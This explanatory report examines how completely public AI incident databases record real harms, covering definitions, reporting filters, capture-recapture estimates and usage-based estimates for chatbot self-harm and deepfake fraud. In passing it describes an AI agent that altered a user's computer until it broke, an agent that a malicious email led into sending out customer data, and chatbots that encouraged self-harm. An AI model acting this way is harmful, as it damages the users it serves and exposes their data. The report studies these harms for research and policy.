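# How much AI failure goes unreported, and how disclosure rules change it

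## What an AI incident is and how one stays out of the record

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a false face-recognition match leads police to arrest the wrong person. Public databases collect such events, mostly from news reports, and researchers and policymakers use them to judge how often AI fails. Many harms never enter these databases. Suppose a lender in a country where few people speak English scores loan applicants with a model that penalises certain postcodes. People in those postcodes pay more for credit or go without. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and after some years the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident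 Monitoring*, give much the same case as an example of a harm that is unlikely to enter a public database.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that editors and volunteers maintain, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its founders had to decide what to call the entries. The slides of the AIID's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) list the words the founders rejected. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice. "Hazard", "threat" and "vulnerability" do not describe events.

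"Incident" stuck, but the main databases disagree about harm that almost happened. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. To decide whether the system is implicated, editors ask if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor and asks for actual harm. Under the definition that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out for it, an AI system's development, use or malfunction must "directly or indirectly" lead to one of four kinds of harm:

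- injury or harm to people's health, which includes psychological harm;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda include near misses in that category. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as a typical near harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counted this as an incident, but it would be a hazard under the OECD's wording.

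Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions agree with the OECD's usage, which also makes counting easier. An incident is harm that happened. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led, or could yet lead, to an incident. A near miss is a hazard in which something happened that could have caused harm but did not. A security flaw that a researcher finds in a chatbot is a hazard but not a near miss, because nobody was exposed to harm.

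The line between a near miss and normal operation is blurry. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker has to cut the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that counts, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down has usually just worked as designed. The rule is sensible for an archive, but it excludes events that engineers could use to measure how often built-in safeguards are needed. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

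On diffuse harm the two databases swap places, and the AIID becomes the narrower. The OECD's definition covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event, and the postcode model fits it without strain. AIID editors want a specific event or a traceable episode. Under their October 2026 guide, a statistical disparity with no identifiable cases behind it is an "issue", the AIID's label for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. (In 2024 Paeth and colleagues had written that the AIID does index harms spread across society, so the line seems to have hardened.)

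Diffuse harms are hard to count even when they are well documented. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and some of their children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. They also find it unclear whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. Database entries can therefore represent very different amounts of harm, which complicates any comparison between the number of entries and the number of people hurt.

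### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters, all of which an event must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

*Detection* requires that someone can notice the harm. A teenager who grows dependent on a companion chatbot over a year may end up badly off without any single event that a parent could have reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that databases probably undercount for this reason. Companies with good monitoring tools also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

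A harm that someone has noticed can still go unrecorded for lack of *attribution*, which means recognising AI's part in it. For example, a screening program might wrongly reject a job applicant. She knows she did not get the job, but the employer writes that the field of candidates was strong, and she has no reason to suspect software.

*Recording* means that evidence of an incident is created and survives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an AI agent (a system that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself) that had remote access to a user's computer and altered it until it stopped working. The case is public because of a social media post. If it had happened in an office that doesn't log what its agents do, a technician would probably have reinstalled the operating system and erased the only evidence.

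The next step is *disclosure*, in which the record reaches someone who reports it. This step can fail when authorities suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, an example given by Mengesha and colleagues. Firms can also stay silent for commercial reasons. A firm might discover that a malicious email tricked its agent into sending out a customer's data, fix the vulnerability and tell nobody. Reporting to the public databases is voluntary, and Ezell and colleagues note that the entries usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which investigators would often need.

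*Capture* depends on how each database finds its material. The OECD's monitor draws on news outlets, so it misses a court ruling that no outlet covers. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and its leaderboard credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. A group this small can easily miss a story in a provincial newspaper, in a language few contributors read. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, relying on media coverage also tilts the databases towards large, English-speaking companies.

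Finally, the report has to fall within the database's *scope*. When a lawyer's AI tool invents a court case, the AIID treats it as an incident if the case appears in a brief filed with a court, but as a product error or an issue if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. The harm from the postcode model could also be excluded at this step. Even if a statistician published the refusal rates by district, and the harm had therefore passed five filters, the editors would file it as an issue rather than an incident if the report identified no individual applicants.

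Losses at successive filters multiply. Take a pass rate of 70% at each, a purely illustrative figure (Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on the filters). Of 100 harmful events, 70 get through detection, 49 through attribution, 34 through recording, 24 through disclosure, 17 through capture and 12 through scope:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

About 88% of the events are filtered out, even though no single filter looks severe. This calculation is valid only if each 70% is a share of the events that the previous filter let through.

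Real pass rates surely differ by kind of harm, and multiplying them across the filters widens the gap. To use invented figures again, a fatal robotaxi crash in an American city might pass each filter 95% of the time, and the postcode credit harm 30% of the time. About 74% of the crashes would then reach the database, against 0.07% of the credit cases. If the two were equally common, the database would hold about a thousand crashes for every credit case. This example shows why a database's mix of harms is a poor guide to the mix outside it, and why one overall figure for unreported AI harm would mean little.

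By the same arithmetic, a disclosure rule alone would have a limited effect. Suppose a law made every organisation report everything in its own records, raising disclosure from 70% to 100% while the other five filters stayed the same. The share of events that reach the database would rise from 12% to 17%. A law that also required companies to monitor their systems and keep logs could raise the share further by improving detection and recording.

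### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of entries in these databases has grown, and it is tempting to read the growth as AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes three things. One is exposure, which they define as "the opportunity for harm to occur": how many conversations people have with chatbots, say, or how many miles automated cars drive. Another is the amount of harm per unit of exposure. The last is how likely a harm is to end up on record, which for a given kind of event and a given database amounts to its coverage, the share of those events that the database contains. Put as a formula:

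recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × coverage

If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled, or two may have risen while the other fell, and the count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Mengesha and colleagues show why the difference matters, using the case of people in the United States who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. They also estimated that the number of such conversations grew from roughly 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm on this measure rose by a factor of 1.7 while use tripled, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to about 33%.

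These estimates are uncertain because they apply OpenAI's figures about its own users to every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty, their model gave a weight of only 59% to the interpretation that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, about 10% to the interpretation that both had risen, and the rest to no clear verdict. The entries and the estimates also count different things. The two entries for 2024 were both suicides, while half of the 12 for 2025 were safety tests or composite stories about a general pattern, so dividing one series by the other would not measure coverage. Still, the number of entries clearly grew much faster than the estimated harm, and if the estimates are anywhere near right, someone who had only the count would have got the trend in risk per conversation backwards.

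Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers, relying on the idea that constant coverage would drop out of any comparison between two years. There are reasons to doubt that coverage is constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and fewer get written up. The paper offers only a guess that underreporting heavily dominates. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, link the rise in reported incidents to the uptake of AI, which is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it.

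The database maintainers accept that their records are incomplete. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor's entries are probably only a subset of what happens worldwide. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat an absence of records as evidence that a country or sector has no incidents, or present counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

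The share of all incidents that a database covers can't be calculated from its contents alone, because they give the number of recorded incidents but not the total. Other fields have estimated that total. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems.

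The number of harmful AI events has to come from sources that do not depend on the news in the same way: usage data, complaints and surveys, court records, the risks that listed companies describe to investors, and AI developers' disclosures about their own systems. Regulators also hold mandatory reports on automated vehicles and medical devices. Data breaches provide a comparison from outside AI, since companies could once keep them to themselves but must now disclose them after two decades of notification laws.

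## What the public incident databases contain and miss

Researchers who count AI incidents usually start from three public databases. Human editors run the AIID and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), while language models fill the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from a news feed. All three depend mostly on journalism, but AIM now has roughly ten times as many entries as the AIID, so the total depends heavily on which database a researcher uses.

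### How entries get in

Anyone can send the AIID a report through a web form, and editors review it before it goes in. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press.

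*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. The contents therefore depend partly on what a few people decide to look for. For example, the entries added between May and July include a concentrated batch from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026), but this does not show that AI fails more often there than in neighbouring countries.

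The AIAAIC works in much the same way. The public submits entries, mostly news stories, and editors review them. Its scope is wider because it also includes non-AI automated systems and "controversies". It often dates an entry only to the month or year, which makes its records hard to match with those in other databases.

AIM is a different kind of thing. The OECD describes a pipeline that runs every day:

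1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes over 150,000 articles and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events with AI-related tags such as "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
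4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's pipeline adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose that window to catch the peak of coverage and acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This matters a lot for AI incidents because a lawsuit or an official investigation can put the same harm back in the news a year later.

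The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked in spring 2026. The OECD put the combined total at about 18,935 in November, when the newest entry was from the 10th, and AIM's front page gave about 19,660 by 5 December. That is an increase of about 29 entries a day. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another, and this increase supports the higher figure.

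The AIID grows more slowly. It had 1,460 incidents in spring, and in mid-November the newest report on its home page was for incident 1828. That is a serial number rather than a count, but the two have stayed close. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, used 1,478 entries from the AIAAIC.

| Database | Who decides what goes in | Spring 2026 | Latest figure |
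|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors, from submissions | 1,460 incidents | Entry number 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Editors, from submissions | 1,478 entries (study of March 2026) | No later figure |
| AIM | Language models, from news clusters | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (5 December 2026) |

### Why the biggest count is inflated

AIM's size is a poor guide to how many separate harms it contains. Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIM and the AIID for their study of chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, AIM returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories. The AIID returned 12 matches, which included six individual cases.

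Chatbot suicides are probably close to a worst case for AIM, because they lead to lawsuits, company statements and months of trend pieces, all of which it can log as new events. The researchers also had to narrow AIM with its preset filters before downloading the data, which may have excluded some real cases. But the same problems are easy to find elsewhere in the monitor.

Of the 17 most recent entries on 5 December, AIM's models had labelled six as incidents. Only two of the six describe a specific harm that took place. In one, a South Korean pupil cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, and in the other, a Vietnamese fabric brand used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. Two others are trend stories, on phishing in Hungary and on the yearly cost of AI fraud in Brazil. Another reports new Chinese rules on insider trading. The last is about a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and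 police stopped before the victim lost any money, so under the OECD's own definition it should be labelled a hazard.

The other 11 entries were hazards, and four of those came from a single story, the warning that AI might soon break widely used encryption. Two covered the resulting fall in Bitcoin's price, one covered browser makers dropping an encryption standard, and one covered a cryptocurrency exchange's new security fund. Three other hazards were warnings from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Seventeen entries are far too few to estimate an error rate for the whole monitor, but they show that its total of "almost 20,000 AI incidents and hazards" can include speeches.

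Human editors avoid most of this, but they still have to decide what counts as one incident. AIID entry 1824 covers a Taiwanese scam ring that, according to prosecutors, used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Entry 1825, which counts equally in the total, covers a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka and injured nobody.

Repeated failures cause a similar undercount. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AIID calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same cause, the same system and similar harm as one already on file. Grouping variants makes sense for engineers, who need to learn about each fault only once, but it makes harm harder to measure, because a chatbot could give the same dangerous advice to ten thousand people and appear in the database as a single incident.

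Yearly totals are also slow to become complete. *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares incidents with companies' securities filings, found a median gap of 117 days between when harm began and the date the databases gave it, among incidents where both dates were known. For a quarter of those incidents, the gap was more than 485 days. Our World in Data warns in the notes to *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, its chart of the AIID's yearly totals, that figures for past years keep changing. The most recent year will therefore tend to look better than it was.

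### Which harms get in

In the same study, Allmendinger and three colleagues merged the records from the three databases into 9,001 incidents and used a language model to sort them by type of risk. Their results give the best available picture of what the databases contain. Malicious use, which includes scams, deepfakes, disinformation and cyberattacks, accounts for 43% of incidents. Failures and limitations of the AI systems account for 13%. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents, the records name no organisation that supplied or used the AI.

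That mix mostly reflects AIM, which was the only source for 68% of the merged incidents. AIM also supplied 72% of the entries in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* and 86% of those in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of harm to children. Pooling the databases therefore largely reproduces AIM's faults instead of balancing them out.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to be biased towards dramatic, English-language stories. They think the most likely entries are sudden, novel and obviously AI-related harms to articulate English speakers, and the least likely are slow harms spread across poor or remote populations. Their argument is well reasoned but based mostly on how news works. Measuring directly how strong the bias is would require a sample of events that never became news.

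The language bias may be weaker than it used to be. None of the six incidents at the top of AIM on 5 December came from an English-speaking country. The five newest reports on the AIID's home page in mid-November included one each from Slovenia, Japan and Taiwan. Front pages are not random samples and can't show how many incidents from non-English-speaking countries are missing, but these show that both databases now reach well beyond the English-language press.

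Newsworthiness is a harder problem because it changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some have gained share of coverage while others have declined or come and gone. A theme's share can fall even as the harm behind it grows, because another theme grew faster or reporters lost interest.

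The OECD also notes that incidents and hazards make up a smaller share of AI news than before, even though they seem to get more attention. This decline fits the suspicion in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that routine failures no longer get reported, but many more stories about product launches and share prices would explain it equally well, so it is weak evidence either way.

The databases contain almost nothing of what companies know about their own failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls founding the AIID in the hope that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents. Eight years later, that has not happened in the way he hoped, which he attributes to legal liability. Engineers need a frank written account of what went wrong, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for it too, so firms record complaints and bug reports and avoid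 calling them incidents. The AIID has tried since 2023 to collect official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents.

Some entries come from an institution's own disclosure. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) added a case in which radiology researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reportedly put patient data into AI tools without authorisation. The source was the institution's notice to its patients, without which a journalist or an AIID volunteer probably would not have heard about the case.

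### Estimating what the lists missed

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total, including events on neither, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists devised it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct disease registers for missing cases. The idea is simple. Suppose AIM contains 30% of the AIID's incidents. If the AIID's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, AIM should contain about 30% of all incidents too, and dividing AIM's size by 0.3 gives the total. Written out, this is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

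N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID and two other databases into a dataset of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 onwards. They used the AIID as of 1 September 2026 and the other two as of 8 September. They first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or linked to the same article. A language model then screened the remaining AIM entries and removed those that reported no actual harm. Next, software grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and a model identified which of the grouped records described the same incident. They counted later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident.

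The result was 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and another 6,129 found only in AIM. Treating the two edited databases as one list makes n1 2,872. The second list is everything in AIM, so n2 is 6,129 plus m, the number of incidents on both lists. The paper does not report m, so the estimates below illustrate what different overlaps would imply.

| Overlap (m) | Estimated total (N) | Share of N in the merged dataset |
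|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 73,300 | 12% |
| 500 | about 38,100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | about 20,500 | 44% |
| 2,000 | about 11,700 | 77% |
| 2,872 (complete overlap) | 9,001 | 100% |

The estimated total is very sensitive to the overlap, m. Halving m from 1,000 to 500 adds more than 17,000 unseen incidents to the estimate. Anyone with the matched records could replace these illustrations with a real figure. That would be worth doing, but the method has problems that a correct m would not fix.

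### How far to trust the estimate

N would be too high if the merge failed to match records of the same event, because m would be too low. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. This is reasonable for their purposes, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate, but it is less suitable for capture-recapture. If the merge found 1,000 matches and missed another 200, the estimate should have been about 17,100 rather than 20,500.

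The 45-day rule probably adds to the missed matches, because the AIID records when an incident happened and AIM records when an article appeared. If the press took three months to report a harm, the dates would be too far apart for the software to compare the two records, unless they shared a link or an identifier.

Entries that aren't really incidents have the same effect. Composite stories that slip through the screening add to AIM's count but have no match in the AIID. If a fifth of the 6,129 AIM-only incidents weren't real incidents, the estimate for an overlap of 1,000 would again fall to about 17,000.

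Other errors lower N, and the biggest comes from shared sources. The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. The lists can't be independent here, because a chatbot scandal on every front page will almost certainly reach both the AIID and AIM, while a story in one regional paper may well reach neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

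To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI causes 100,000 harmful events in some period. Of these, 5,000 get heavy news coverage, 5,000 get a brief local story and 90,000 never make the news. The AIID records 40% of the heavily covered events and 5% of those with a brief local story, while AIM records 80% and 20%. Neither database records any of the events that never make the news.

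- The AIID has 2,000 + 250 = 2,250 events.
- AIM has 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 events.
- If the two work independently within each group, the overlap is 1,600 + 50 = 1,650.

N = 2,250 × 5,000 / 1,650 ≈ 6,800

The method's estimate of 6,800 is about two thirds of the 10,000 events that reached the news, and less than 7% of all 100,000 harmful events. The error can't be detected from the two lists. The 90,000 unreported events don't affect the calculation, and N would still be 6,800 if there were a million of them.

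Lists can also depend on each other in the opposite direction. If AIID editors seek out places and topics that the big outlets neglect, the overlap shrinks and N goes up. But most contributors pass on what they happen to read, so shared coverage is probably the stronger influence.

Splitting the data by year and type of harm would help, because events within a group are more alike. It would also deal with the fact that the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and that press interest in AI has hardly been constant since 2016. The trouble is that the groups soon become tiny. Take the chatbot cases from 2025, where the AIID had six individual cases and AIM had three. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how many were the same. If there were none in common, the formula would divide by zero, so statisticians use a corrected version for small samples, known as Chapman's estimator:

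N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are on both lists, and 27 if none are. Both totals are far below the researchers' estimate of roughly 4 million harmful conversations that year. Most of those conversations presumably did not end in a death or an injury, so no one would have written an article about them.

A third list makes it possible to model how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. The AIAAIC could serve as the third, but it relies on news too, so it would help little in estimating events that no outlet covers. A list from outside journalism, such as a regulator's file of compulsory crash reports, would be much more useful. If the AIID contained one in ten of the crashes in such a file, that would be decent evidence about its coverage of crashes, but not of other kinds of incident.

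Taken at face value, an overlap of 500 to 1,000 would put the number of newsworthy AI incidents since 2016 between 20,000 and 40,000. Even if someone confirms that overlap, the range would cover only newsworthy incidents. The total for all AI harm must be higher, but capture-recapture on news databases cannot show by how much.

### Bounds when coverage is unknown

An alternative is to report the range of estimates the data allow, rather than a single number. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. The analyst lets unrecorded events be anything logically possible, instead of assuming they resemble recorded ones.

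Consider the finding that 43% of recorded incidents involve malicious use. What is the share among all incidents, recorded or not? If c is the databases' coverage, then:

overall share = c × 43% + (1 − c) × share among unrecorded incidents

The last term is unknown, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If coverage is 44%, which corresponds to an overlap of 1,000, the overall share is between 19% and 75%. If coverage is 10%, the overall share is between 4% and 94%, so the databases barely narrow the range.

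Ranges like these are useless for some purposes, but narrowing them requires an assumption that readers can inspect. One might argue that scam victims are often too embarrassed to come forward, so malicious use must be at least as common among unrecorded incidents as among recorded ones. At 44% coverage, that assumption narrows the range to between 43% and 75%. Someone else might argue that deepfakes get more press than software faults, so malicious use must be no more common among unrecorded incidents than among recorded ones. That would give a range of 19% to 43%. Both arguments are plausible, and a survey of victims could test them.

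The same approach works for totals, since the number of incidents can't be lower than the number on record if the record doesn't overcount. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases as a lower bound, and they think that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is surely true for harmful conversations with chatbots. It is less reliable for deaths and injuries, because 77 AIM entries turned out to cover only three individual cases, so duplicates need to be removed before counting.

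The databases provide no matching upper bound on the total number of incidents. If they covered between 5% and 50% of incidents, the 9,001 merged incidents would imply a total of about 18,000 to 180,000, but those two percentages are guesses. To estimate coverage from evidence, researchers need to know how many people use a system and how often it harms them, including harms that nobody reports.

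## Estimates of harm from usage data, complaints and surveys

An analyst can estimate how often a chatbot responds badly to a dangerous subject by multiplying the number of users by how often they raise the subject and how often the chatbot then responds badly. This estimate can be compared with the number of cases in the databases. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in the United States about suicide and self-harm. For fraud, the evidence includes complaints from victims and some old surveys showing how few victims complain.

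### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers started from the number of people who use chatbots each week. They then used a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in a given week. That came to more than 1.2 million people worldwide. Finally, the researchers set the share of such conversations with an undesired response, meaning one that encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it, separately for different periods.

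| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Share with an undesired response | about 60% | about 33% |
| Conversations with an undesired response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |

The 12 million are conversations, and one person may have had many of them, because the 0.15% is a weekly figure and someone who is suicidal in March may well still be suicidal in April. If each person had one such conversation in any week they were counted, the total could come from as few as 230,000 people who talked to a chatbot about suicide every week of the year, or from as many as 12 million who did so once.

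On the same assumption, 12 million conversations would require about 154 million weekly users, a number equal to nearly 60% of the US adult population. That seems high as an average for 2025. Either the total is somewhat too high or people in distress have more than one such conversation a week.

The share of undesired responses is harder to check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced responses that fell short of the company's standard by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses in tests with suicide-related prompts rose from 77% to 91%, which means the share that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%. The researchers' average of 33% for 2025 is higher than both figures. It could be right, because older models may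 have done worse earlier in the year and a set of test prompts is not a sample of real conversations. If the share had been 23% all year, the 2025 total would be about 2.8 million instead of 4 million.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the researchers' question also covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe content is, which lets some of it past the company's blocks. If the software behind the 0.15% has the same weakness, the true rate is higher.

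Dividing the growth in harmful conversations by the growth in all conversations shows that harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level:

1.7 / 3 ≈ 0.57

The paper prints this ratio upside down, which a reader could easily mistake for a rise.

To test how firm the fall in harm per conversation is, the researchers gave each of the four totals (conversations and harmful conversations, in each year) a margin of error. A margin of 2 means that 95% of plausible values lie between half and twice the estimate. The researchers drew random values for all four totals and counted how often each result came up. With a margin of 2 on all four, harm per conversation fell in about 80% of the draws.

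However, the simulation draws the totals independently, even though they are related. The number of harmful conversations is the number of conversations multiplied by the undesired share, so an error in the number of users affects both totals and cancels out when one is divided by the other. Whether the risk per conversation fell therefore depends only on whether the undesired share fell, and much of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

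An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers measured exposure as the number of people in the US who use chatbots for emotional support. Lacking a direct figure, they estimated this from survey answers about using ChatGPT to learn things or for entertainment, which gave 64 million people in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. For harm they used the OECD's monitor (AIM), where matching entries rose from 8 to 55 and the number of affected people implied by those entries rose from between 9 and 17 to between 100,000 and a million. By that measure harm grew far faster than use, and they classified the risk as escalating. The later method is better because it measures harm and exposure in the same unit, but the reversal shows that the earlier data gave the verdict little support.

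### How much of this the AIID contains

The researchers had a language model read each of the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025 and give a lowest and highest plausible number of people harmed. The totals were 10,014 and 110,025. Set against 4 million harmful conversations, that gives:

10,014 / 4,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

110,025 / 4,000,000 ≈ 2.8%

Counting entries instead of people gives 12 entries in 4 million conversations, or 0.0003%. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of roughly 800 to 9,000.

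Neither is a reliable measure of coverage. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the people in the harm count. An article that mentions thousands of users in distress adds thousands to the count even if it documents none of them. The researchers compared the model's judgments of whether an entry matched the question with those of human raters, and found about as much agreement as among the raters themselves. They reported no such comparison for the harm counts.

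Each percentage is also a number of people divided by a number of conversations. If, for illustration, the 4 million conversations came from 400,000 people who had ten each, the same 12 entries would cover between 2.5% and 28% of the people affected.

More importantly, a response can be undesired without injuring anyone. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. A kind reply that never mentions outside help could presumably count as undesired, as would one that encourages a suicide attempt. Nobody has measured how many people come to physical harm after a poor reply. The AIID surely covers far more than 0.0003% of deaths linked to chatbots, because deaths are much more likely than bad responses to make the news. If chatbots had contributed to 60 deaths in a year and the database held six, it would cover 10% of the deaths while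 still missing almost every bad response.

### Fraud complaints

Fraud victims sometimes report the crime themselves, which creates a record that doesn't depend on journalists. In the US, people can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Mengesha and colleagues used IC3 figures to study investment scams that involve deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices).

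| IC3 complaints | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All investment fraud | about 48,000 ($6.57 billion lost) | about 73,000 ($8.65 billion lost) |
| Cryptocurrency "pig butchering" scams | about 42,000 ($5.8 billion) | about 62,000 ($7.28 billion) |
| Investment fraud complaints that mention AI | no figure | about 4,400 ($632 million) |

In a pig-butchering scam, the fraudster befriends the victim over weeks or months before proposing a fake investment. These scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, accounted for about 85% of investment-fraud complaints in 2025. Only 6% of complaints mention AI, but victims mention it only if they suspect it, and they are less likely to suspect a better deepfake. The share of investment fraud that uses AI is probably between 6% and 85%, a range too wide to be very useful.

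Only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, according to work quoted by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers therefore multiply the number of pig-butchering complaints by about 20, and estimate roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

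Those totals are probably too high. The 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017 and covers consumer fraud of every size. The average investment-fraud complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $118,000, and someone who lost that much is surely more likely to contact the authorities than someone who paid $40 for a diet pill that didn't work. But the 4.8% covers complaints to any government body, so the share that reaches IC3 may be lower.

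The table below shows how much the answer depends on these two unknowns. The 25% is an invented figure for a group of victims who complain much more often.

| Complaints counted for 2025 | Victims if 4.8% complain | Victims if 25% complain |
|---|---|---|
| Those that mention AI (4,400) | about 92,000 | about 18,000 |
| All pig butchering (62,000) | about 1.3 million | about 250,000 |

The AIID had 21 matching entries for 2025, or about one for every 840 victims even using the lowest victim count in the table. One entry can cover many victims, but the model's estimates of how many people the 21 entries represent ranged from 23 to 970,166, which is too wide to use.

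Harm from voice-cloning scams is even harder to estimate. The April version of the paper found 11 matching AIID entries for 2022–2023 and 101 for 2024–2025. The FBI recorded only about $5 million in losses for 2025 from "distress scams", in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Losses across all complaints linked to AI were $893 million. As an upper limit, the researchers used losses from all imposter scams reported to the FTC, with or without AI, which were $2.95 billion in 2024 across 845,806 reports.

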